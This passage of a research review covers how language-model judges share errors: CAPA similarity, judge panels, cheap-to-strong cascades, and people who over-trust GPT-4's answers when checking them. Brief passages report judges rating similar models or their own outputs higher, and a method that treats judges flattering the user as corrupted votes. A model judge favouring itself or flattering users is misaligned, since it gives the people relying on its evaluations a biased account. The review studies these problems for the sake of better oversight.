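The second term assumes that independent models spread their mistakes evenly over the wrong options. CAPA is 0 when two models agree as often as independent models with the same accuracies would, and approaches 1 when they confidently give the same answers.

Goel and colleagues give an example with two questions, each with options A and B. The correct answer is A on the first question and B on the second. One model gives A a probability of 0.9 on the first question and 0.8 on the second, and the other gives A 0.7 and 0.6.

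- Observed agreement is 0.66 on the first question (0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3) and 0.56 on the second, an average of 0.61.
- Each model gives the correct option an average probability of 0.55, so chance agreement is 0.55² + 0.45² = 0.505.
- CAPA is (0.61 − 0.505) / (1 − 0.505) = 0.21.

A measure based only on the chosen answers would call these models identical, since both choose A twice.

CAPA also works without probabilities, by treating each chosen answer as certain. Suppose two evaluators answer 1,000 four-option questions. Both are right on 720, both are wrong on 120, and each alone is right on 80. Their phi is 0.5 regardless of which wrong options they choose, but their CAPA is 0.54 if they always choose the same wrong option when both are wrong and 0.19 if they never do.

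### Judges score similar models higher

Goel and colleagues gave 39 models 8,707 questions from MMLU-Pro in two formats. They used the multiple-choice answers to measure each model's accuracy and its similarity to each judge. The models also answered in their own words, and nine judges marked those answers right or wrong without an answer key.

All nine judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and score. Much of this is legitimate, because more accurate models deserve higher scores and also resemble a good judge more. After controlling for accuracy, the correlation remained statistically significant for every judge, at 0.60–0.65 for the five smaller judges and 0.35–0.45 for the four with at least 32 billion parameters.

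The control for accuracy is imperfect, because it used multiple-choice accuracy while the judges marked free-text answers. Instruction-tuned models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and Google's Gemma 2 families did unusually well in free text, and five of the nine judges came from those families. Some of the apparent favouritism may therefore have been deserved. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, though the Llama model had the higher multiple-choice accuracy (51% against 41%). Judges from Meta's Llama family and from Mistral also showed the effect, which is harder to explain this way. Goel and colleagues also had five judges mark the free-text answers using the answer key, and those marks would have made a better control.

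Shared mistakes could also explain why judges favour their own answers to factual questions. A judge will tend to accept its own wrong answers, many of those from a closely related model, and fewer of those from an unrelated one. It can therefore overrate its own answers without recognising that it wrote them.

Evidence from 2026 only partly supports this explanation. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) tested judges that handle images as well as text. All favoured their own output, and Qwen-based judges favoured other Qwen-based models in nine of 12 pairings. But in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026), only eight of 20 models favoured their own answers. Nine, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, were biased against them, and three showed no clear bias. Similarity cannot explain the nine models' bias against themselves, since no other model is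 more similar to a judge than the judge itself. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites earlier research on another possible influence, a preference for text that the judge finds predictable.

### Learning from a model that makes different mistakes

Overlap also matters when one model's verdicts are used to train another. In weak-to-strong training, a larger model (the student) learns from a smaller model (the supervisor) that labels its training data, and the student can become more accurate than the supervisor. Goel and colleagues tried this with 12 pairs of models on 15 language tasks.

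Student models gained more on tasks where they had been less similar to their supervisor before training. The correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85, but it shrank to −0.35 after controlling for the initial gap between the two models' accuracies.

Students averaged 75.1% accuracy before training on their supervisors' labels and 82.5% afterwards, above the supervisors' 79.2%. To find out what the students had learned from their supervisors, Goel and colleagues also trained copies of the students on correct labels, then looked at questions that the supervisor got right and these copies got wrong. Students trained on the supervisor's labels answered 42.2% of those questions correctly, compared with about 12% of the questions that both the supervisor and the copy got wrong. The students had apparently picked up knowledge they lacked from the supervisor, which they could not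 have done if it had made all the same mistakes.

### Why stronger models share more mistakes

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 open models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. CAPA rose with accuracy on both MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks. It rose in all 14 MMLU-Pro subjects, and a version of CAPA that doesn't use probabilities also rose with accuracy. One alternative measure, which compares the models' probabilities directly, showed no trend. That is a little surprising, because it doesn't correct for accuracy and so should rise as models get more answers right.

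Part of the trend may come from the multiple-choice format. Weak models that guess among three wrong options will match a third of the time. If stronger models can rule out two of those options, they will match every time they are wrong. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike, and CAPA's chance term does the same. This overlap still affects judging, because a judge that finds the remaining wrong option convincing will accept it from other models. A shared preference for certain answer letters seems less important. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) found such a pattern across 24 models, but it depended on one small model.

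Stronger models may also make similar mistakes because only hard questions are left for them to get wrong. Goel and colleagues found that similarity was nearly constant across levels of difficulty and rose slightly for the hardest questions. But they averaged over all five accuracy groups, so this doesn't show whether similarity still rises with capability among equally hard questions. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) added question difficulty to the calculation of chance agreement, which greatly weakened some earlier findings of excess agreement and reversed others. This can overcorrect because difficulty is estimated from the models' own answers. If every model has learned the same falsehood, the question looks hard and their shared error is counted as chance agreement.

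Wrong reference answers explain some of the overlap, but probably not most of it. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 models on rough numerical estimates. Their errors correlated at about 0.65 on measures that limit the influence of outliers. An audit flagged 5.5% of the reference answers as possibly wrong, and removing those items changed the average shared error by only 5.3%.

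Checks of individual questions suggest that some apparent shared errors are grading mistakes. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) examined six questions on which four models gave the same answer and were marked wrong. Two of the answers were right, but the grading program had failed to recognise them. The paper counts the other four as real errors, though in one of them the models gave an energy per mole and the key gave the same quantity expressed per gram.

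Forecasting questions avoid the problem of faulty answer keys because events determine the answers. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini correlated at 0.77 on average, compared with the 0.1–0.3 it cites as typical of people. I would treat the comparison with caution because the human figure comes from earlier research. A surprising outcome also pushes every forecaster's error in the same direction, so forecasters who always said 50% would have perfectly correlated errors.

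The best evidence that the models themselves contribute to shared errors comes from Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*. They collected answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how well a file compressor could shrink two models' answers together. Answers with similar structure compress better as a pair. Models whose answers differed more in structure shared fewer wrong answers on ten separate benchmarks. The correlation was modest, averaging −0.22 after controlling for accuracy and similarity of meaning. But hard questions, tempting options and wrong labels affect all models, so they cannot easily explain why some pairs share more wrong answers than others.

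The roles of architecture and training data are harder to separate. Goel and colleagues compared two Falcon3 models, one a transformer (the design behind most language models) and one built on an alternative called Mamba, with Llama and Mistral transformers. In all four comparisons, the Mamba model was less than half as similar to the other model as the Falcon3 transformer was. For instruction-tuned models compared with Llama, similarity (CAPA) was 0.07 for Mamba and 0.17 for the Falcon3 transformer. Goel and colleagues conclude that changing the architecture may not be enough to make models more diverse. Their results still suggest that architecture matters, though one Mamba family is a small sample.

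Similarity also rose more steeply with capability among instruction-tuned models than among base models, which have not had that training. Goel and colleagues suggest this may be because developers use similar instruction data. But overconfidence from instruction tuning could also contribute, because CAPA is higher when models agree confidently than when they agree hesitantly. None of these experiments tested the effect of shared data directly by training otherwise identical models on different text and comparing their mistakes.

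## Nine model judges voting, and a cheap judge backed by a stronger one

A developer who knows that model judges share mistakes can try two inexpensive designs. One adds more judges and lets them vote. The other, a cascade, lets a cheap judge decide the easy items and passes uncertain ones to a more expensive judge. Researchers tested both in 2026 and found that overlapping errors limited how much either could improve accuracy.

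### Nine judges labelling the same sentences

Kohli gave nine models a natural language inference task, in which a judge reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or leaves it open. For example, "Two boys are kicking a ball in a park" implies "The boys are outdoors", contradicts "The boys are asleep", and leaves "The boys are brothers" open.

An earlier project, ChaosNLI, had collected labels from 100 people for every item. Kohli took 1,000 items from each of ChaosNLI's three datasets. MNLI and SNLI use the three labels above, while AlphaNLI asks for the more plausible of two explanations. A third of each sample came from items on which people mostly agreed, a third from the middle, and a third from the items on which they disagreed most. Kohli counted the label most people had chosen as correct.

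The judges came from seven model families. OpenAI and Meta supplied two models each, and Anthropic, Google, Alibaba, Mistral and DeepSeek one each. On MNLI, the judges were individually wrong on 28% to 36% of items, and the phi correlation between two judges' errors averaged 0.391. The formula for effective votes then gives:

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9 / 4.13 = 2.18

Five judges from this pool were worth 1.96 votes on average, so the other four added about a fifth of a vote. No number of judges with this much overlap could be worth more than 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6 votes. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, later gave the same three tasks to 32 models and got between 1.97 and 2.23 effective votes.

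To measure how much accuracy the panel loses because its judges' errors overlap, Kohli simulated a panel with the same nine judges but independent errors. For each judge, he tabulated how often it gave each label, given the correct label, separately for items with low, medium and high human disagreement. He then drew nine votes per item at random from those tables, took the majority, and repeated this 10,000 times. The simulated panel was right on about 94% of MNLI items, while the real panel was right on 72.0%, barely better than its best member.

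| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective votes | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 | 1.99 |
| Panel accuracy | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
| Simulated independent panel | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |

Kohli added RewardBench, a different kind of task, as a check. The judge chooses the better of two chatbot answers, and the benchmark fixes in advance which is better.

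Unanimous verdicts were also less reliable than they would be if the judges erred independently. On MNLI, all nine judges were wrong on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected under independence. The nine gave the same label on 319 items, and that label was wrong on 29 of them, or 9.1%, compared with an expected rate of about 0.02%. Unanimity still carried some information, because the majority was right only 63% of the time when at least one judge dissented.

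*CulturalRiddles* used two judges and scored an answer only when both gave it the same score, which left 1.78% of all answers unscored. The judges tended to split on answers that people also found hard to score. Two native speakers who scored some of the answers disagreed about correctness on 27% of those that split the judges, 8.4 times as often as on the others. Agreement between the judges was a less reliable sign that a score was right, because each judge rejected 25–29% of valid answers that differed from the reference answer, compared with about 5% of answers that native speakers had simply marked correct.

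### Changing the prompts, the members and the weights

Kohli tried several common remedies on the MNLI items, and none recovered more than a sliver of the missing 22 points.

| Change | Effective votes | Panel accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.18 | 72.0% |
| Reworded prompt | 2.17 | 72.5% |
| Labels listed in reverse order | 2.15 | 72.9% |
| More random sampling of answers | 2.17 | 71.8% |
| Step-by-step reasoning before the verdict | 1.94 | 69.2% |
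| Votes weighted by each judge's accuracy | 2.18 | 72.2% |
| Votes weighted by the Dawid–Skene method | 2.18 | 70.7% |

Step-by-step reasoning raised the average correlation to 0.456. Kohli thinks this is because the models reason alike and so make more of the same errors. That is plausible, but he compared only their verdicts, not their reasoning.

Using one judge per family didn't help either. When Kohli kept only the most accurate judge from each of the seven families, the panel was worth 1.93 votes, compared with 2.09 for an average panel of seven from the same pool. Judges from the same family were only slightly more correlated than judges from different ones, and the three most correlated pairs each combined models from different companies. The highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Choosing the best model in each family also means choosing strong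 models, which tend to fail on the same hard items.

Weighted voting gives some judges more influence than others. Measuring judges' accuracy directly requires items with known answers, but Dawid–Skene, a method from 1979, estimates it without them. It starts with a provisional answer for each item, such as the majority label, and estimates each judge's error rates against those answers. It then uses the error rates to update the answers, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing. A judge that usually agrees with the others therefore gets a low estimated error rate. This inference is reasonable when errors are independent, but correlated judges also agree when they are wrong, so the method can give them extra weight for their shared errors.

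Kohli's third scheme, borrowed from the theory of investment portfolios, gives less weight to judges whose errors overlap. It reached 72.4% on MNLI and closed a fifth of the gap on RewardBench, but it lowered accuracy on AlphaNLI from 88.7% to 86.2%. The two more stable schemes closed at most 11% of the gap on any dataset. (Methods that model the shared cause of the errors explicitly come up in "Statistical methods for judgements that share a bias".)

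Removing a judge often worked better than reweighting. Kohli's panel of nine became more accurate on MNLI when he dropped any one of six judges, and the largest gain, 1.3 points, came from dropping Gemini 2.5 Pro. Li and colleagues searched for better panels by starting with the five or seven most accurate judges and replacing up to two of them with models whose errors overlapped less. Panel accuracy rose by 0.10 to 1.10 points, even though the removed judges ranked in the top six individually and their replacements ranked between 15th and 32nd. The most accurate judges therefore don't always make the most accurate panel, but the gain is small and the search needs labelled items.

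Other aggregation methods address a different problem, the failure of a single judge. *RoPoLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky) treats failures such as refusing to answer or flattering the user as corrupted votes. It shows that even one corrupted judge can bias standard polling without limit, and proposes a more robust way to combine scores. But robust methods generally limit the influence of a judge whose scores differ from the rest, and if most of the panel shares an error, that judge may be the one that is right.

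### How far the human labels shape the result

A real panel could not be expected to reach the 94% in Kohli's simulation. The simulation treats two items as equally difficult if people disagreed about them to a similar degree. But the models' disagreement correlated only weakly with people's (rank correlation 0.30), so an item that is easy for people can still mislead models. Two unrelated judges that were both misled by its wording would count as dependent.

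When items were sorted by human disagreement into ten levels instead of three, difficulty explained 13.5% of the MNLI shortfall rather than 6.8%. A measure of what is hard for models would probably explain more. The panel's accuracy is 72% regardless of what causes the shortfall.

The reference labels are a second weakness. Of the 51 MNLI items that all nine judges got wrong, 36 came from the most contested third. On average, 35% of people chose the panel's answer on those 51 items, and on 22 of the items fewer than half chose the "correct" label. Some of the shared errors are therefore better described as minority opinions.

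The main finding holds despite this objection. RewardBench does not rely on a poll of 100 people for its labels, and it gave the lowest figure of the four, 1.99 votes. Even on the 179 MNLI items where at least 80% of people chose the same label, the nine judges were worth only 2.67 votes.

In one measure that didn't use the majority label, Li and colleagues treated the 32 judges' votes as an estimate of how human opinion was divided on each item. They then calculated how many randomly chosen people would give an equally good estimate. The answer was 2.3 people on MNLI, 3.75 on SNLI and 3.4 on AlphaNLI. Adding more judges of the same kind would have raised these figures to at most a projected 2.4, 4.0 and 3.7.

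Kohli's comparison with people is much weaker. He estimated that human panels are worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes on the same items, about twice as many as the models, and suggested that the deficit is specific to language models. But he had no panels of individual people to measure, so he simulated raters by drawing ten labels per item from the pooled human answers, as if annotators were interchangeable. A simulated rater's labels can come from a different person on every item, so they don't reflect any one person's habits, such as calling every doubtful pair neutral. Real raters with the same background or training could share more errors than the simulated ones.

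The comparison also favours the people because the reference label is their own majority view, so any mistake that most of them made is counted as correct. Careless slips would also raise their number of effective votes. The safety tasks in "People and AI judging eight sets of safety tasks" provide better evidence on panels that include people.

### Panels that beat their best member

Kohli was testing an idea that *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) had popularised with more encouraging results. That paper compared a panel of three small models (Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5) with GPT-4, then the usual judge. On question-answering tasks, each judge decided whether a model's answer matched a reference answer, and the panel's verdict came from a vote.

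| Cohen's kappa with human annotators | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel of three | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |
| Best single member | 0.749 | 0.902 | 0.873 |
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |

The panel clearly beat GPT-4, but partly because of GPT-4's prompt. When Verga and colleagues told GPT-4 not to "overthink", its kappa on Natural Questions rose to 0.725. Kohli says their findings conflict with his because they compared the panel with the average judge. But they also report each judge's results separately, and the panel did slightly better than its best member on two datasets and slightly worse on the third. Kohli found something similar on MNLI, where the panel and the best judge were practically tied.

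A panel had a clearer advantage at ranking models. On one question set, each model that also served as a judge inflated its own score more than any other judge did. Since the three judges came from different families, each inflated a different model's score, and averaging diluted the effect. The panel's ranking correlated at 0.92 with the ranking from public votes on Chatbot Arena, compared with 0.88 for the best single judge and 0.82 for GPT-4. The panel also cost seven to eight times less than GPT-4.

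*SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026), a study at Amazon, provides the best recent evidence for panels. Judges read a product description and decided whether it supported a stated attribute, contradicted it or left it open. If the description of a laptop stand says "Silver Finish", the colour silver is correct, black is incorrect and a weight of 1.2 kg is unknown. The study used seven models with three different prompts each, giving 21 judges, all of which judged 12,726 products in four languages.

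The judges' errors correlated at 0.36 on average, so the 21 judges were equivalent to 21 / (1 + 20 × 0.36), or about 2.6, independent votes. Yet the panel was right on about 95% of products, three points more than the best single judge at 92.1%. Using different models did help here. Errors correlated at 0.53 between two prompts for the same model and at 0.34 between models. Three models with one prompt each averaged 91.8% accuracy, compared with 89.9% for one model with three prompts.

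A similar number of effective votes can go with such different results because phi adjusts for how often judges are wrong, while a majority vote depends on how many judges are wrong about the same item. If two judges have the same error rate a, the chance that one is wrong when the other is wrong is:

a + φ × (1 − a)

The average judge was wrong on 32.5% of Kohli's MNLI items and on 12% of the products. Putting in those averages and the two correlations gives roughly:

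- MNLI: 0.325 + 0.391 × 0.675 = 59%
- Product attributes: 0.12 + 0.36 × 0.88 = 44%

When one judge was wrong on MNLI, most of the others usually were too, so the vote tended to confirm the mistake. A judge's mistake about a product was usually outvoted, because most of the other judges were right.

Whether a panel beats its best member also depends on how far ahead that member is. On MNLI, the panel was 4.5 points more accurate than the average judge and the best judge was 4.3 points more accurate, so the two were about even. On the product task, the panel was about 7 points above average and the best judge only 4, so the panel did better. A panel can lose on an easy task if one judge is well ahead of the rest, because the others will sometimes outvote it when it is right. On RewardBench, Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone was right 95.5% of the time and the panel 92.7%.

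The panel's three-point lead on the product task may be inflated, because its own votes helped determine the reference labels. A program had generated each product description with an intended label. Scarinci and colleagues accepted that label without review if the panel agreed with it, which happened for 88.9% of products. An expert decided the rest. The panel therefore scored 100% on the accepted labels, while a single judge was marked wrong whenever it disagreed with the panel on one of them.

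An audit of 400 accepted labels found 12 errors, which implies an error rate of about 2.4% among all accepted labels after weighting the sample to match them. Counting those errors would lower the panel's accuracy from 95% to about 93%. It could lower or raise the best judge's score, depending on how often that judge had correctly dissented, so the panel's lead could shrink but not grow. The audit found no errors among 100 labels on which all 21 judges agreed, compared with 9.1% on MNLI, so how far unanimity can be trusted evidently depends on the task.

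Kohli's comparison is biased in the other direction, because he identified the best judge using the correct labels, which a developer often lacks. The best judge also differed by dataset: it was Qwen3-32B on MNLI but Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SNLI. A panel gives a developer with no labelled items some protection against picking a poor judge. Single judges in the product study ranged from 76% to 92%. A developer who can label a few hundred items can check whether one judge is enough, and Kohli's estimate of effective votes also settled by about 200 to 300 items.

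### A cheap judge with a stronger one behind it

A cascade saves money by running the expensive judge only on items where the cheap one is unsure, whereas a panel runs every judge on every item. Rao and Callison-Burch, in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested whether a cascade could also improve accuracy when its two judges are of very different kinds.

The cheap judges were decision models, which give probabilities instead of written verdicts. The main one was TypeSafe's Jev, and the other was Perplexity's Decider. The costlier judges were ordinary language models that reason before answering and explain their verdicts. All the judges applied the same written criteria to the same 5,003 cases from nine datasets, which included chemistry answers, medical advice from chatbots and essays by English learners. Seven datasets used graded scales and two used yes-or-no criteria.

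Judging everything with Jev cost about six cents. Three models from their vendors' faster, cheaper ranges, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, cost between 29 and 325 times as much. In 27 comparisons with these models, Jev was significantly more accurate in four and significantly less accurate in four.

In the cascade, Jev judges every case and reports its confidence. If the confidence reaches a chosen threshold, Jev's verdict stands. Otherwise, a fallback language model judges the case, and its verdict replaces Jev's. The cascade can be more accurate than the fallback alone only if Jev is confident mainly when it is right, and is right on some cases that the fallback would get wrong.

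Jev's confidence was moderately informative on six of the seven graded datasets. When one right and one wrong verdict were picked at random, its confidence was higher for the right one 57% to 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. On the seventh dataset, the learners' essays, the figure was 49%.

### The fallback repeats the confident mistakes

Rao and Callison-Burch took Jev's 12 most confident errors from each graded dataset, 84 in all, and checked the three language models' verdicts on the same cases. Of those 252 verdicts, 242 (96.0%) repeated Jev's wrong answer. Independent errors would have produced a rate of 50.3%.

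That baseline is high because it accounts for the judges' shared tendencies. Suppose the human label on an essay is level 2 and Jev gives it level 1. A language model that marks most level-2 essays as level 1 will often match Jev's mistake, even if nothing about this essay misled both. For each error, Rao and Callison-Burch therefore counted how often the same language model gave that wrong answer to other cases with the same criterion and human label. The excess over 50.3% shows that the judges also make the same errors on individual cases beyond what their shared tendencies explain. Similarly, 86.5% of the Decider's most confident errors were repeated, compared with an expected 47.9%.

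Some of these "errors" may be faults in the human labels. In the six graded datasets with several raters per case, the raters disagreed on 62 of the 72 sampled errors. Elsewhere in the data, two of three raters called an answer entirely accurate even though it said an SD card needs no power supply. Jev and all three language models marked the answer down, and all four were counted as wrong.

Disputed labels can't explain the result on HealthBench, the dataset of medical advice. Rao and Callison-Burch sampled 12 of Jev's confident errors there, and the doctors who supplied the labels were unanimous on 11. The language models repeated Jev's answer in 32 of 36 verdicts, compared with about 10 expected.

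### What a cascade can gain

HealthBench also gave the best result for a cascade under the standard settings. With the most favourable threshold, Jev kept 270 cases and passed 136 to Gemini. The table leaves out cases that both judges got right or both got wrong.

| | Jev's verdict kept | Passed to Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Only Jev right | 18 | 15 |
| Only Gemini right | 10 | 32 |

Compared with Jev alone, the cascade corrected 32 verdicts and spoiled 15, a gain of 17 out of 406, or 4.2 percentage points. But a developer willing to pay for Gemini could have used it on everything. The cascade and Gemini give identical verdicts on the cases passed on, so the cascade can beat Gemini only on the cases that Jev keeps:

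gain over fallback = share kept × (first judge's accuracy on kept cases − fallback's accuracy on kept cases)

Jev was right on 86.3% of the kept cases and Gemini on 83.3%. Because 66.5% of cases were kept, the cascade gained 0.665 × 3.0, or 2.0 points, over Gemini alone. That gain rests on eight verdicts and could be chance. Gemini was right on 79.6% of HealthBench overall, so it too did better on the cases where Jev was confident. If Gemini's accuracy had been unrelated to Jev's confidence, the cascade would have gained about 4.5 points.

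The formula implies that even high accuracy by the fallback on the cases it receives cannot raise the cascade's accuracy above that of the fallback used alone. On HelpSteer2, a set of chatbot answers, one threshold passed 51 cases to Gemini. Only Gemini was right on 16 of them, and only Jev was right on one. The cascade still finished 1.5 points below Gemini, because Jev was slightly less accurate than Gemini on the cases it kept.

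With the cheaper language models as fallbacks, no cascade that started with Jev beat the best single judge by more than 2.7 points in any setting. Even that figure overstates the gain, because Rao and Callison-Burch chose the threshold on the same cases they used to measure it. When they replaced the fallbacks with the vendors' higher-priced models, the cascades gained at most 1.7 points over the best judge from either price range.

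The savings were much larger. On seven of the nine datasets, a cascade set to match the best language model cost less than half as much as that model, usually with a small loss of accuracy on new cases. The overlap in errors helps here, because keeping Jev's verdict loses no accuracy when the fallback would have made the same mistake.

A second judge adds accuracy only where it is right and the first is wrong, and its overall accuracy is a poor guide to how often that happens. Suppose the first judge is wrong on 200 of 1,000 cases. A second judge with 85% accuracy might be right on 60 of those 200, while another with 75% accuracy might be right on 120. But if the less accurate judge decided every case, it would also get 170 cases wrong that the first judge got right, compared with 10 for the more accurate judge. It is therefore useful only if there is a way to tell when to consult it.

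Rao and Callison-Burch's results show how hard it is to find such an indicator. On LFQA, a set of long answers to everyday questions, the best single judge was right on 71.5% of cases, but at least one of four judges (Jev and the three language models) was right on 82% of the graded ones. Picking the right judge for each case would have improved accuracy, but neither confidence nor voting achieved much of that improvement. The middle verdict of the three language models never beat the most accurate judge on any dataset. Adding Jev as a fourth voter never helped significantly, and the middle verdict was the same wrong answer on 82 of Jev's 84 most confident errors.

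The Decider made different mistakes from the language models on the learners' essays, but that didn't produce a useful cascade. It was right on 47% of them, compared with 30% for Gemini, the best of the three language models. A cascade from the Decider to Gemini beat Gemini by 17.4 points, but almost all of that gain came from the Decider, because Gemini was right on only 9.4% of the cases the Decider got wrong. The Decider alone beat the cascade, reaching 51%, when it was asked for a score instead of a choice between levels.

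## People checking answers they have already seen an AI give

A person can also act as the second judge, and might catch mistakes that another model would repeat. But people often see the AI's answer before checking it, and two biases can then pull their verdict towards the AI's. Automation bias is the tendency to assume that a machine's answer is correct and to pay too little attention to information that contradicts it. It may lead a rater to skip the check. Confirmation bias is the broader tendency to favour information that supports an existing belief, wherever the belief came from. It may leave a rater more certain of a wrong answer even after a careful check.

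In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave people time, money and web access to check an AI's answers, and found that checking often made them more confident in the AI's mistakes.

### Twenty minutes of research per question

Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers in the UK to answer 48 questions over several weeks. Each question had two possible answers and covered contract law, evidence law, surgery or Lojban, an invented language. GPT-4 (the June 2023 version) had answered 36 of the 48 correctly. Participants knew only that its answers were right most of the time.

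For each question, participants used a slider to estimate the probability of each answer at three points:

1. before seeing GPT-4's answer
2. after reading GPT-4's answer and its reasoning
3. after about 20 minutes of online research, during which they could not use chatbots

About half of them, chosen at random, also received six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help people check its answer. One item asked for the better Lojban translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." The options differed in one word, *klaku* or *krixa*, which GPT-4 translated as "cry" and "scream" respectively. GPT-4 rated looking up both words as high priority and other checks, such as whether the opening phrase meant "At the funeral, I", as lower priority.

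The longer version of the paper, *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), adds a group of ten people who did the research without AI help.

| | GPT-4's answer and guidance | GPT-4's answer only | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Standard deviation between people | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.12 |

The guidance did not significantly change accuracy. Neither group was more accurate than GPT-4 alone (0.75), so participants would have done at least as well by copying its answers without doing any research.

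The ten people without AI help had about the same average score, but their scores varied much more. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people in the main experiment, and two scored only 50% and 58%. The people who saw only GPT-4's answers had unusually similar scores. If each had been wrong on 26% of questions at random, their scores would have had a standard deviation of about 0.06, but the actual figure was 0.04. This suggests that they tended to get the same questions wrong, as people following the same answers would, though some questions were probably also hard for everyone. A vote among such raters would correct few of their mistakes.

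### When finding nothing wrong counts as proof

Participants' first estimates were close to 50–50. They became more confident in GPT-4's answer when they read it, and more confident again after their research. Their confidence also rose on questions GPT-4 had got wrong, though by less. This was true even of the last 39 participants, who could earn a $15 bonus for each correct answer.

Participants' written explanations suggest why. Many treated a failure to find a contradiction as confirmation. One put the probability that GPT-4's answer was correct at 100% because there was "no information which specifically disputed the answer", but the answer was wrong. Another made little progress on a legal question and leaned towards the AI's answer because the AI was usually right.

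A search that finds no contradiction is some evidence that an answer is right, but how much depends on how often the search would expose a wrong answer. Suppose an AI gives 100 answers, of which 75 are right, and a non-expert's search exposes 5 of the 25 wrong ones. Of the 95 answers that survive, 75 are right, so confidence in them should rise only from 75% to 79%. Someone who becomes certain after this search has greatly overestimated how many errors it catches. If the search exposed 20 of the 25 wrong answers, confidence in the rest should rise to 94%.

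A well-calibrated checker would also become less confident in wrong answers on average. In the first example, confidence falls to zero for 5 of the 25 wrong answers and rises to 79% for the other 20, so the average drops from 75% to 63%. In the experiment, average confidence in wrong answers went up.

Confirmation bias is a plausible explanation, but the experiment does not isolate it. The questions GPT-4 got wrong may also have been ones where the easiest web pages to find were misleading, so people might have reached the same wrong answers without seeing GPT-4's. Testing this would require randomly assigning some people to research the questions without seeing GPT-4's answers, then comparing the groups on the 12 questions it got wrong. The ten people without AI help were not part of the randomised experiment, and their overall accuracy does not show which questions they missed.

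### Why the guidance didn't help

Much of GPT-4's guidance was unhelpful. For each of its 12 wrong answers, Recchia and colleagues asked an expert which of the six research questions GPT-4 suggested were likely to lead a non-expert towards the truth. Every set contained at least one such question, but on average the expert chose only 39% of the questions, and only 55% of those GPT-4 had marked as high priority.

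The same model wrote the answers and the guidance, which may be part of the problem. If GPT-4 overlooked an exception to a legal rule, it might also fail to suggest looking for one. In the Lojban example, the first four research questions were mostly about checking claims in GPT-4's answer. Checking those claims can expose a false one, but it can also confirm several true ones and miss whatever the answer left out.

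Compared with people who had no guidance, those who received it also moved less towards GPT-4's answer when it was right, but just as far when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues suggest that the extra reading may have divided participants' attention or led them to follow the list mechanically.

Among the first 67 participants, those with guidance were slightly but significantly less accurate (0.72 against 0.74). The difference disappeared among the last 39, who had the bonus and somewhat different instructions. With so few people in the second group, it's hard to tell whether the changes helped or the first result was partly luck.

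A common recommendation is to have people judge before they see the machine's verdict. *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?*, a blog post, cites a 2024 experiment by Agudo and colleagues in which people often agreed with a system's wrong assessment if they saw it before making their own. The post adds that if developers use people's corrections as examples for the model judge, the judge will learn from verdicts it has already influenced.

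Recchia and colleagues' participants gave an estimate before seeing the AI's answer, but most had little basis for one. For questions like these, it would probably be more useful for people to do their research before seeing the answer. That would take the same 20 minutes, though people would lose any help the answer gives in knowing what to search for.

These results come from an old model and from people with little relevant expertise. Experts might know what evidence to expect and notice when it was missing. Every question had two options, so rejecting GPT-4's answer meant accepting the other one, which is not the case when someone finds a flaw in a long report. The findings about wrong answers rest on only 12 questions. Written guidance is also a simple form of help. "Google DeepMind's fact-checking experiments: dividing the work between people and AI" compares ten forms of assistance,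 some of which worked better than others.

### The strategy behind an earlier success

In an earlier experiment with more encouraging results, *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) had people answer difficult questions while chatting with an unreliable AI assistant. The participants did substantially better than either the model alone or people without help. They described cross-examining the assistant and asking it for specific facts, strategies that Bowman and colleagues suggested contributed to the result.

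Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations and found instead that, on a set of exam-style questions called MMLU, participants sent more messages when they ended up with a wrong answer. They sent an average of 5.6 messages for wrong answers and 4.5 for right ones. In a replication with a stronger model, the averages were 5.8 and 3.6. In the original data, accuracy was highest when participants sent no messages.

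This is consistent with people answering the questions they know and accepting the model's answers to the rest. It doesn't show that questioning the assistant did harm, because people probably asked it more about harder questions.

A person can improve on a model's answers without evaluating any of its arguments. Suppose a person taking a test of 100 four-option questions knows the answers to 30 and guesses on the rest, for an expected score of 47.5. The model gets 70 right, including 21 of the 30 the person knows. If the person answers those 30 and copies the model on the other 70, they get 30 + 49 = 79 right, which is more than either would get alone.

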